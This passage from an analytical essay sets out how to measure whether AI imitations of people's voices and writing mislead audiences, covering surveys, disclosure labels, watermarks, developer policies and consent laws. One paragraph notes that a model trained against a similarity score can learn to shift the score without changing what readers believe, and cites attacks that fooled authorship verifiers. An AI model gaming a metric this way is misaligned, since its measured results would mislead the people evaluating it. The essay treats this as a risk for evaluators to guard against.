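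Training on a person's voice, sounding like him, and reminding listeners of him can occur in any combination. A developer might train a model on thousands of speakers, including Greene, and produce a voice that sounds like none of them. An actor might sound exactly like him even if Google had never used Greene's recordings. A listener who had never heard Greene would not think of him on hearing a perfect copy of his voice.

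A legal claim may not require an answer to all three questions. Breyer's reasoning makes the training source less important to Greene's claims, and the right of publicity does not generally require confusion. A developer that wants to know whether its product misleads people still has to ask them what they believe, even if it can prove that it hired an actor.

The false belief people are most likely to form about NotebookLM is that Greene approved the use of his voice. Someone who uploads a document and receives a podcast two minutes later knows that Greene did not record it. But the user might think he had licensed his voice, especially since, as Boies Schiller Flexner point out, celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow have licensed theirs to Speechify, another company that turns text into audio. A friend who receives only the audio file might think that Greene himself is speaking.

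### Language models as respondents

Another way to avoid recruiting people is to simulate them. The evaluator writes a profile, say of a 52-year-old who visits the neighbourhood website twice a week. She gives a language model the profile and the library column, and asks it who wrote the column. She repeats this with 300 profiles and counts the answers. The result looks much more like a survey than a cosine distance does, because it contains answers to the survey's questions.

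The model's answers depend on its training data rather than on what the neighbours know, which is what a confusion survey needs to capture. A model trained on twenty years of the columnist's work might recognise her style every time, but it would have no means of doing so if it had never been given her work. The evaluator could write into the profiles that 38% of the neighbours recognise the columnist's genuine columns, but she would have to survey people to learn that figure. She also couldn't be sure that a model told to play an occasional reader would answer without using details such a reader would have forgotten.

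Beliefs about whether the person approved the imitation raise a similar difficulty, because they shift with what the public assumes about permission. A model's training data may predate a widely reported licensing deal. The evaluator can tell the model about the deal, but she still has to guess how many people have heard of it.

Haverals and Martin's experiment with *Exercises in Style* gives reason to doubt that models respond to text as people do. Reversing the authorship labels changed AI judges' choices about two and a half times as much as people's, although the two groups saw slightly different labels. An evaluator who used the models to predict a byline's effect on people would have greatly overestimated it. Wang and colleagues also warn that language models used as judges may favour text they generated, which is a problem if the model that wrote the column is also used in place of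 the neighbours.

More simulated respondents would not correct such errors. If a model predicts 50% confusion when the true figure is 30%, asking it 10,000 times produces a very narrow interval around 50%. Using several models would reveal some of their disagreements, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Simulated respondents are still useful before the real survey, for tasks that don't require their percentages to be right. A model can suggest how people might misunderstand a question, such as by taking "approved" to mean approved by the website's editor. It can also produce a few hundred varied answers for coders to practise on.

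### Checking a substitute against people

To justify replacing respondents, a developer would have to run the software and a proper survey on the same outputs and compare the results. Suppose the survey finds that 20 of 60 columns mislead an appreciable share of readers. The software attributes 12 of the 60 to the columnist, including 8 of the 20 misleading ones.

| | Misleads readers | Does not mislead readers | Total |
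|---|---|---|---|
| Software classifies as hers | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Software classifies as someone else's | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The software classifies 44 of the 60 columns correctly, or 73%, which is only slightly better than the 67% a developer would get by calling every column harmless. A developer that released every column the software classified as someone else's would release 12 of the 20 misleading ones.

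The developer should compare simulated respondents with real ones on the percentage misled by each column, as well as on how the columns rank. If four columns mislead 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of people and the simulated figures are 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is 20 points too high. Such a simulation could help identify the most misleading column, but it could not show whether any column was misleading enough to block.

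The comparison needs enough people to be informative. With 30 readers per column, chance alone typically moves a result of 30% by about 8 points, so a disagreement of that size on one column is weak evidence about the software. The developer should average the software's errors over many columns and decide beforehand how large an error it can accept.

The developer should also check the software on columns, imitated people and language models that played no part in setting the threshold. The test should include the cases the software is most likely to get wrong, such as a parody with an exaggerated habit, a text with copied sentences, and a poor imitation under the person's real byline. Authorship and approval need separate checks, because software that predicts one may be useless for the other. A new model may write with different habits, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison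 from time to time and can't stop surveying people altogether.

### Where software helps anyway

Similarity software works well for choosing which outputs to survey, because it can score thousands of columns overnight and pick out those closest to the person's own writing. As with the checklist of confusion factors, the evaluator should still add any column with a byline and a few of the rest chosen at random.

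Similarity software can also help check the controls. If a supposedly neutral column scores as close to the columnist's work as the imitation does, the evaluator should re-examine it before paying 300 people to read it. For voices, a speaker comparison tool could help her find a control voice that differs clearly from the original but matches its accent and sound quality.

Software has its clearest advantage over respondents in detecting copied text. A program can compare an output with every column the writer has published and list the shared sentences, which no respondent could do from memory. The evaluator can then read the matches, so she doesn't have to trust a score. She can also remove the copied sentences and test the edited version in a second survey to see whether the rest of the imitation still misleads anyone.

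A developer could compute the same scores after each update to its model and repeat the survey if they change sharply. But it should not train the model to get a high or low score, because the model can learn to change the score without changing what readers believe. Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment in which deliberate attacks using openly available language models caused authorship verification systems to accept an impersonation up to 78% of the time. A developer that trained its model to stay above the distance threshold might produce columns that used different apostrophes but still convinced the neighbours.

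## Testing whether a disclosure corrects the false belief

A developer whose imitations mislead people can attach a notice saying that AI produced them or that the imitated person was not involved. The notice helps only if people see it, believe it and change their minds. Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by Superhuman, published such a notice for a tool that put real writers' names on AI-generated advice, but few users would have found it.

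### Grammarly's borrowed experts

Grammarly launched the tool, Expert Review, in August 2025. On its product page, *Expert Review*, Grammarly offered "feedback inspired by real experts" and compared the tool to having "trusted expert reviewers by your side". The named experts included novelist Stephen King, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and investigative journalist Julia Angwin. None of them appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026).

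Angwin described the tool in her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). The user first saw messages that Grammarly was reading the text and finding experts to review it, then the line "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a summary of her career. Her name then appeared beside passages in the text, with short comments such as "Sharpen the opening". A user who clicked on a comment got a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as inspired by her, and could press a button to insert an example.

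In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton found Grammarly's disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page. It said that references to experts did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement. In the tool itself, Newton saw the journalist Kara Swisher's name in blue beside a colleague's draft, with nothing next to it to show that AI had written the advice.

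People disagreed about whether "inspired by" was a sufficient warning. In the comments on Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, one reader called it a conventional signal that somebody had not authorised a product, though he conceded that the public might not know the convention. Another replied that Grammarly had attached specific advice to specific people. John Kaag, a philosopher who recorded 30 hours of material for a licensed chatbot, told Times Higher Education that using scholars' names implied an endorsement or participation they had never agreed to. Users had some reason to assume a licensing deal, since PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* reports that another AI company offered a writer $2,000 for a licensed clone.

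The "Verified" badge in the store listing, Superhuman's *Expert Review*, may have added to the confusion. It meant that people had reviewed the software for quality and support, but a user who read about "trusted expert reviewers" just below it could easily have thought that Superhuman had verified the experts.

Superhuman first let experts opt out by email, then announced on 11 March 2026 that it was disabling the tool. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and said that very few people had used it. Angwin sued the same day on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Superhuman had used without consent. Mehrotra said her legal claims had no merit. As of June, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed Judge John G. Koeltl as the judge in the case and showed no news coverage after the filing.

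Angwin alleges that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers believe the experts were giving the feedback or were at least associated with it. She offers no survey to support this, but she may not need one because her legal claims don't depend on confusion. She relies on California's and New York's publicity laws and, as an alternative, on unjust enrichment, a claim that Superhuman should not keep money it made at the writers' expense. She could therefore win even if every user had read and understood the disclaimer.

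### Disclaimers in trademark cases

Trademark judges have been sceptical of disclaimers for decades, and the judge in Woody Allen's case was sceptical of the tiny credit for a "celebrity double". In 1987 the Second Circuit considered a campaign in which the cable channel Showtime used its rival's name in slogans such as "Showtime & HBO. It's Not Either/Or Anymore." Some of the material carried a disclaimer that the two services were unrelated. The court cited a 1986 review by the consumer psychologist Jacob Jacoby and the lawyer Robert Raskopf, which concluded that disclaimers generally don't work, especially those that depend on a short word such as "not". A hurried reader can notice both names and miss the "not". The court held that a company in Showtime's position had to produce evidence that its disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion.

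An evaluator can adopt the same rule for AI labels and assume that a label does nothing until a survey shows otherwise.

### Labelling the imitation and the control

To test whether a label corrects the false belief, the evaluator needs to show both the imitation and the control with and without the label, and assign people to the four versions at random. If the evaluator tested only the library column, fewer people might name the columnist simply because the label changes their answers about any column. A neighbour who reads "AI-generated" may stop guessing at local writers altogether, whatever the style. The chatbot should write the control too, so that the label is true of both.

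Suppose each group has 300 readers and the label is a line above the headline that reads "This column was generated by AI". The table shows how many readers named the columnist as the column's author, its approver or both.

| | Imitation | Control | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 96 (32%) | 42 (14%) | 18 points |
| With the label | 60 (20%) | 36 (12%) | 8 points |

The label reduced the confusion due to the columnist's style by 10 points, from 18 to 8. Confusion fell by 12 points for the imitation, but it also fell by 2 points for the control, which had no imitation. A developer that tested only the imitation would report that its label cut confusion by 12 points.

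That estimate is less precise than either net figure, because it combines the sampling error of four groups:

standard error = √(0.0336² + 0.0298²) ≈ 0.045

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.045 ≈ 0.012 to 0.188

The label probably helped, but it might have reduced confusion by as little as 1 point or as much as 19. Halving the width of this interval would take four times as many readers. Net confusion of 8 points remained, with an interval from about 2 to 14, so the developer cannot claim that the label solved the problem.

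Respondents should see the label where real readers would see it. If Grammarly had tested its disclaimer at the top of a survey page, the results would not have shown how well it worked where users actually encountered it. Suppose a label reduces net confusion from 18 points to 8, like the one in the table, but appears on a support page that only 5% of readers open. Net confusion across the whole audience would then be 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 18 = 17.5 points, only 0.5 points lower than with no label.

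The same design would suit Expert Review. The evaluator could show users a comment with Angwin's name alone, with "inspired by" beside the name, or with the full disclaimer beside the name. A control group would see the same comment from an unnamed "AI editor". Angwin describes a paid tool, but Grammarly also offered five free suggestions a day, so the sample should include people on the free plan. The evaluator should also record whether users chose the expert themselves, because someone who has typed "Julia Angwin" into a box may be less inclined to think that Angwin is reading the draft. The 2025 product page invited users to type in the experts they wanted, but Newton could not choose a reviewer when he tried the tool in March 2026.

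### A label can correct one belief and leave the other

The label "AI-generated" describes how a text was produced, so it addresses whether the columnist wrote the column. But a reader can fully believe the label and still think she licensed the chatbot. The figure of 8 points combines these two beliefs, so the evaluator should separate them, as she did for the unlabelled groups.

| Belief about the columnist | Net, without the label | Imitation, with the label | Control, with the label | Net, with the label |
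|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote it | 11 points | 24 (8%) | 21 (7%) | 1 point |
| She approved it | 11 points | 42 (14%) | 18 (6%) | 8 points |
| Both | 4 points | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) | 1 point |
| At least one | 18 points | 60 (20%) | 36 (12%) | 8 points |

In this example, the label nearly eliminates the style's effect on the belief that she wrote the column, but removes only three of the 11 points it added to the belief that she approved it. That reduction could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −4 to 10 points. Among readers of the imitation, the share who think she approved the column without writing it rises from 10% to 12% with the label. Some neighbours who would have said "she wrote it" may instead have thought "a chatbot wrote it, so she must have signed up with them".

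A developer could try a longer label, such as "Generated by AI. The columnist it imitates did not write or approve it." This addresses both beliefs, but it also reveals that the column is an imitation, which prompts readers to look for the person imitated. If the label names her, it may make a neighbour think of her when he otherwise wouldn't have. Jacoby and Raskopf's findings suggest that he might skim past "did not" and remember only the name.

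The longer label is also difficult to test with a control. A control column in another writer's style would carry a label describing an imitation it doesn't contain, and people might name the columnist only because they can't think of another local writer whom an AI would imitate. A more general wording, such as "Generated by AI without the involvement of any newspaper columnist", would be true of both versions. The evaluator could show this wording to two more groups and compare their beliefs about approval with those of the groups shown the short label.

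She must also make sure the label is accurate. A developer who used the general wording on every output by default would eventually mislabel a column from a writer who had agreed to take part.

### Noticing, believing and being influenced

When a label fails, the evaluator needs to know why. Readers may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed it but thought it was wrong, perhaps because the column seemed too good for a machine. They may also have believed the label and still been influenced by the column. A bigger label could fix the first problem but would do little for the other two.

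After the questions about authorship and approval, she could ask whether the page had a notice about how the column was produced and, if so, what it said. The unlabelled groups should answer too, because some people will wrongly remember seeing one. She could then ask those who saw the label whether they believed it.

Random assignment makes the whole labelled group comparable with the whole unlabelled group. The evaluator loses that advantage if she calculates confusion only among readers who noticed the label. Those people are probably careful readers, who would also have noticed that the column was too kind to the bus company, so many of them might have avoided the mistake with no label at all. Suppose that 60% of those who saw the labelled imitation remembered the label, and that 12% of them named the columnist, compared with 32% of the rest. Together these make the 20% in the table.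 A developer might announce that its label cuts confusion from 32% to 12% once people notice it, but part of that difference may be due to how carefully the two groups read.

Several recent experiments show that people can believe a label and still be influenced by the content it describes. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Each participant watched a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. When the researchers then asked about the person's guilt, most of those warned still relied on the video, including people who said they believed the warning.

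The experiments were somewhat artificial. The supplement to the preprint, Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, describes the man in the first two experiments as John Carter, a fictional local politician filmed in a bar with a glass of wine. Participants knew nothing else about him, so some may have thought the researchers wanted them to answer from the video. Readers who have followed a columnist for twenty years have plenty of other evidence about her and might find it easier to discount a fake.

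A related study published in August 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a video of a fake witness accusing someone else of a crime. The researchers tested a specific warning that the video was fake, and whether giving participants further reasons to distrust the witness would strengthen it. Those reasons did not make the warning more effective.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 participants. The deepfakes planted false memories of scandals and in some cases reduced intentions to vote for the target by up to 20%, though they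 were not consistently more effective than plain text. More encouragingly, a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the deception. The results of the two studies may differ partly because a researcher's full explanation is much harder to overlook than a line above a headline.

In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 92% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much people changed their minds.

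This last result is less worrying than it sounds, because a good argument for closing a library is just as good if a chatbot wrote it. A neighbour who believes the label and finds the argument convincing has made no mistake about the columnist. A fake confession is different, because a confession is evidence of guilt only if the person really made it. The harmful influence of an imitation would be to change what people think the columnist believes.

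At the end of the survey, the evaluator can ask whether the columnist supports closing the branch. Suppose the column argues for closure and, among readers who saw the label, 30% of those who read the imitation say she supports it, compared with 18% of those who read the same argument in another writer's style. The imitation would then have misrepresented her views to about 12 in 100 readers, even though almost nobody thought she had written it.

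Some research on labels doesn't measure beliefs. In *Combating deepfakes*, Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026) varied the colour and concreteness of warning labels for 317 social media users in China, and measured how they engaged with the videos and whether they intended to check them. Those outcomes matter to a platform, but someone may decline to share a video while still believing the person in it is real.

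### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosures. It divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally.

Providers of systems that generate text, audio, images or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially change the user's input. Providers must also design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

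Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, in a way people can perceive, no later than when someone first encounters it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition can cover a cloned voice but not a written column. In evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer may disclose in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.

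Deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both text and deepfakes are also exempt from disclosure when the law authorises their use to detect or prosecute crime.

If the man had posted the library column in an EU country, its readers might well have seen no label. A library's closure is surely a matter of public interest, but the Act does not treat someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. If a local news company had published the column, it could have avoided the duty to label it by having an editor check it and taking responsibility for it. In both cases, the chatbot's provider would still have had to mark the text in a machine-readable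 way.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market by then, the European Commission had proposed delaying the marking duty until 2 February 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an earlier date, 2 December 2026.

Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose whether an imitated person agreed. A deployer could comply with a label like the one in the survey, which left 8 points of net confusion about approval.

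### Marks that readers cannot see

A sound file can carry a mark in its metadata or as an inaudible pattern in the recording. Plain text can't carry either, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. A University of Maryland team published an influential method in 2023. In 2024, Google described a different one that was already in use in its Gemini chatbot. The EU's marking duty gave other providers a reason to follow in 2026.

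A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at most points several tokens would fit. Before each choice, the Maryland method uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the favoured ones. The division changes at every step, so no particular word becomes noticeably common. Someone with the key can later repeat the divisions and count how many favoured tokens the text contains.

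Suppose that half the vocabulary is favoured at each step and that the library column has 900 tokens. Ordinary writing would contain about 450 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(900 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15. A count of 540 is six standard deviations above that average and would occur by chance in about one in a billion texts. The evidence is much weaker in short passages. A 50-token quotation with the same proportion would contain 30 favoured tokens, and about one in ten ordinary passages of that length has at least that many. Paraphrasing the column also weakens the mark, because it replaces the tokens that carried it.

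Google's method makes candidate tokens compete in several rounds, with secret scores deciding the winners. In both methods, the provider tries to keep the watermark from changing how the text reads, and the more it succeeds, the less a reader can learn from the watermark alone. The neighbours don't have the secret key or a reason to look for a watermark. They would benefit only if the website ran a detector and showed them a label based on the result, and they noticed and believed it. If the detector catches 90% of AI columns, the website labels half of those, and 60% of readers notice the label, then on average only 27% of an AI column's readers learn anything from the watermark.

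Even a perfect detector would identify only the chatbot, not the writer it imitated. The man's unauthorised column would carry the same watermark as one the columnist had licensed from the same chatbot. A developer should therefore report how often software detects its marks separately from how many people still hold each false belief, because a high detection rate can coexist with net confusion of 18 points.

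### Copies that have lost the label

Labels often disappear when people share content. A reader may crop the notice out of a screenshot of a column or paste only the column's text into a group chat. A podcast may announce at the start that the narrator's voice is synthetic, but a listener who receives a thirty-second clip from the middle won't hear the announcement.

The evaluator should copy the work in the ways people share it and test each kind of copy as a separate version. For the column, the versions might be the labelled page, a cropped screenshot, and text pasted under a friend's message. Each needs a control in the same form. A copy may mislead more or fewer people than the original page would have without its label. A friend's "look what she's written now" could raise the number, while odd line breaks in pasted text might lower it.

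Suppose the copies turn out to have the same 18 points of net confusion as the unlabelled page. If 600 people read the labelled page, with 8 points of net confusion, and 1,400 read copies, the column misleads 0.08 × 600 + 0.18 × 1,400 = 300 people, compared with 360 without any label. The label more than halves confusion on the page but prevents only a sixth of the false beliefs overall, because most readers never see it. Moving the notice into the first sentence of a 700-word text might protect more readers than a larger banner, since anyone who pastes the whole column would paste the notice too.

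Detection software needs a separate test on the same copies. A screenshot removes any metadata, though a program could extract the text and check it for a watermark. The evaluator should run the detector on pasted, shortened, translated and reworded versions, and on columns written by people to count false alarms.

To test whether widespread labelling makes unlabelled imitations more misleading, she could show half the respondents a website where other AI columns carry labels and the other half the same site without the labels. Both groups would then read the same unlabelled imitation. If more people in the first group name the columnist as its author, the labels on the other columns have made the imitation more convincing.

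## Setting rules for what a model may imitate

A developer that knows how often its model's imitations mislead people still has to decide which ones to allow. Its rule must specify what makes a request unacceptable. The rule may prohibit deception, such as a piece that readers would wrongly think a particular columnist wrote or approved. It may prohibit imitating her without her consent. Or it may prohibit a type of content, as when a company refuses to clone any election candidate's voice, even if the candidate consents and listeners wouldn't be misled. A confusion survey gives direct evidence of whether an imitation deceives people, but it can't show whether the columnist consented.

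### What developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This would allow an obviously artificial impression, or a perfect clone that the speaker had licensed. A separate clause lists impersonation alongside fraud and scams without defining it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) required a product that simulated another living person to have either explicit consent or a clear label such as "parody". A clearly labelled imitation that still misled many listeners would have satisfied the 2023 rule but might not satisfy the current one, which depends on whether people could be confused.

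Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans impersonating real people to "falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". The ban does not cover clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. An earlier version banned such impersonation only "without consent or legal right". The current clause lacks that phrase, so on its wording the columnist's permission would not excuse a column that misled readers about who wrote it. This could matter if she let a chatbot fill in for her during a holiday, though it is debatable whether someone acting with her permission is impersonating her. A further rule, for politics, bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official.

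A help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists fraud and using someone's image without consent as two of the misuses the company looks for. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* applies to what people upload rather than what a model generates. It bans unauthorised impersonation that may harmfully mislead viewers, including AI copies of a voice that make a channel appear "owned or authorised by that individual". That wording covers a false belief about approval, whereas OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's general one concern authenticity and origin. When YouTube staff review a request to remove a video, they also consider whether the video is satire and whether it features a public figure.

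Voice companies rely more on consent. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received a robocall that used a fake Joe Biden voice made with ElevenLabs software. According to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), the chief executive had said the company would remove audio that impersonated people without permission, but its website allowed some clones of public figures. The next month the company added a list of "no-go" voices that included candidates for president or prime minister in the US and UK, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company policies, recorded in May that ElevenLabs had stopped distinguishing between public and private figures in its consent clause. Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), revised in October, people can report that someone has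 used their voice without consent, and the company considers the purpose and circumstances of each potential violation.

The *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* of LANDR, a music software company, bars users from intentionally replicating another person's voice without consent or legal right. Character.AI, a chatbot company, also tells users not to use anyone's "name, likeness, or persona" without permission or outside permissible contexts, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas.

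| Company | Main trigger | Satire or public figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lack of consent combined with possible deception | No specific clause |
| Anthropic | Deception | Exempts disclosed parody, satire and fiction; extra rule for candidates and officials |
| Google | Lack of consent for images; deception for fraud | None on the help page |
| YouTube | Lack of consent combined with deception | Both considered when someone requests removal |
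| ElevenLabs | Lack of consent | Purpose and circumstances considered |
| LANDR | Lack of consent, or harm to the person | None in the voice clause |
| Character.AI | Lack of consent | Same rule for public and private people |

None of these clauses mentions writing style, although "persona" might cover it. For pictures, OpenAI has used a content rule: it said its 2025 image tools would refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. That rule didn't stop the Studio Ghibli pictures, since Ghibli is a company. The man who asked for the library column broke no rule by asking. If he broke one, it was by posting the column where readers might mistake its origin, and neither he nor the developer can know whether readers were mistaken without asking them.

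No developer or standards body appears to have published a confusion survey as an evaluation of a model. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of how distinctive machine-generated works are, notes that even trademark law depends on judges' intuitions about what consumers understand. When companies ban content that "could confuse authenticity" or "mislead audiences", they presumably depend on their reviewers' intuitions too.

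### Laws that require consent

Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which Woody Allen and the actors suing Lovo invoked, forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 50 makes this a crime, and section 51 lets the person sue. New York courts generally don't treat news, fiction or satire as "trade", even when sold for profit.

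Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to an older state law that protected names, photographs and likenesses. It covers simulated voices as well as real ones, and it applies to companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas. It also lets record labels enforce the rights of artists under contract. Liability again depends on lack of consent, with exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them.

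The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would create a national right of this kind. The version introduced in May defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. Anyone who made such a replica available to the public, knowing that the person had not authorised it, could be sued. So could a company that knowingly offered a product primarily designed or marketed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. The maker of a general-purpose tool would not be liable just because a customer misused it.

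The bill addresses deception mainly by limiting one of its exceptions. A documentary or biographical work may include a replica of its subject, but generally not if it gives the false impression of being an authentic recording in which the person took part. A producer could use a survey to show that viewers did not form that impression. A survey could also help to establish whether people recognised the voice, but not whether the speaker had consented.

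None of the three measures covers writing style. The New York and Tennessee laws would cover the columnist's name in an advertisement for a chatbot, but the federal bill covers only voices and visual likenesses. It would not have helped Julia Angwin, whose complaint was about the use of her name on written advice.

### The dispute over the federal bill

The NO FAKES Act has appeared four times since 2023, counting an early discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, replacing its text with the committee's own version, *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow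 Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The main sponsor, Chris Coons, argues that people should decide how others use their voices and faces when AI can make them appear to say things they never said. Blackburn presents the bill as a tool against scams and part of a single national rulebook for AI. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes broad support from the entertainment industry, including an open letter with more than 16,000 signatures from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. YouTube and TikTok, which would have to remove replicas, also back it.

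These supporters mostly talk about deception, but the bill would also cover a clone that every listener knew was artificial. A law aimed only at deception could be narrower, so the broader rule needs another justification, such as a speaker's interest in choosing how her voice is used.

Most of the criticism concerns free speech. Cruz asked whether the bill might catch satire from sites like The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares. The version introduced in May excludes replicas used in "bona fide" satire or parody, consistent with the public interest, so a satirist would have a good defence in court. But a platform that receives a complaint has to decide much earlier whether a joke is bona fide, and Roll Call reports that platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove replicas face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group,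 predicts that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill another layer of internet censorship.

The concern about platforms seems more serious than the one about courts, since a platform loses almost nothing by deleting a doubtful video. The sponsors added a procedure for users to contest removals, but Bos calls it unworkable. Even if it works, topical satire may be stale by the time it reappears. She also complains that the bill doesn't create a uniform national standard. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, lists preemption of future state laws among the bill's provisions, which suggests that existing laws such as Tennessee's would survive.

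Judge Oetken had been troubled in the Lovo case by the problem of a newcomer who happens to sound like an established actor. The committee dealt with this by adopting an amendment that limits liability when a replica coincidentally resembles someone who isn't famous.

### A film title and a dog toy

Trademark judges have had to decide how much confusion to accept for the sake of a joke or a story. In 1986 Federico Fellini released *Ginger and Fred*, a film about two fictional Italian dancers who had made their living imitating Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued. Of 201 likely filmgoers surveyed for her case, 38% said she had something to do with the film, including 14% of the whole sample who thought she had been involved in making it.

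In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the Second Circuit ruled against Rogers even assuming the survey was valid. It held that the Lanham Act does not normally apply to the title of an artistic work unless the title has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source or content. Fellini's title was the characters' stage name and contained no claim that Rogers had taken part. The court accepted that some people would draw the wrong conclusion, but thought the interest in artistic expression outweighed that risk.

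Rogers's 14% is almost the same as the 15% that helped the makers of Beefeater gin in their case against a restaurant. But a restaurant can serve the same food under another name, while a film about imitators of Ginger and Fred loses something if its title can't mention them. Four years after Rogers's case, in a dispute over a book about the television series *Twin Peaks*, the same court said that likely confusion could still outweigh artistic freedom if it was particularly compelling.

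Parody gets less protection when it is used as a brand. VIP Products sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with a label that read "Bad Spaniels" and joked about a dog soiling a Tennessee carpet. The whiskey company's survey found 29% confusion. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the special protection from *Rogers* does not apply when a company uses someone's mark as a trademark for its own goods. VIP had itself called Bad Spaniels a trademark. The humour counted only as part of the ordinary confusion test, where it still mattered because an obvious parody is less likely to confuse people.

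When the case went back to the trial court, the judge found in January 2025 that confusion was unlikely. He still ruled against VIP on a separate claim, which did not require confusion, that the toy tarnished a famous brand by associating it with excrement.

These rulings do not bind a developer deciding what its model may write, but they suggest questions to ask about parody, criticism and fiction. One is whether the work needs the imitation. A spoof in which the columnist falls in love with a bus driver needs her voice. So does a column that a critic invents entirely from her habits to show how predictable she has become. A novel with a columnist like her as a character might need it too. All three could mislead a few hurried readers, but blocking them would deprive everyone else of the joke, the argument or the story, so the developer should first try a clearer label.

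The developer should also ask whether the work includes a false claim it doesn't need. The columnist's byline on a joke site is part of the joke, and the site's name makes that clear. A closing note of "reprinted with her permission" adds nothing to most parodies and could easily mislead people into thinking she approved.

Finally, the developer should ask whether her identity is being used as a product name. A single spoof is a work about her, but a subscription service that sells daily advice under a pun on her name uses the pun as a brand, much as VIP used Bad Spaniels. The developer then has less reason to tolerate mistakes about whether she is behind the service.

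### When nobody is deceived

A survey showing zero net confusion would not resolve every complaint about an imitation. The columnist might object even if every reader understands that a chatbot wrote the library column and that she had no part in it. She may dislike a machine producing endless copies of her manner, particularly in support of a closure she opposes. A voice actor can also lose income, because a customer who buys an openly labelled clone has no need to hire the actor.

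The objection is persuasive for voices. To clone Paul Lehrman's voice, a company needs recordings of Lehrman, so it knows whom to ask and can stop if he refuses. Consent laws for voices also leave other actors free to speak naturally, as long as the laws don't make people liable for coincidental resemblance. Bukingolts, in *Mimetic AI Systems*, treats imitation of people's words, voices, bodies and artistic styles as a single regulatory problem. But a consent rule that works for voices could do considerable damage if a developer applied it to words and styles.

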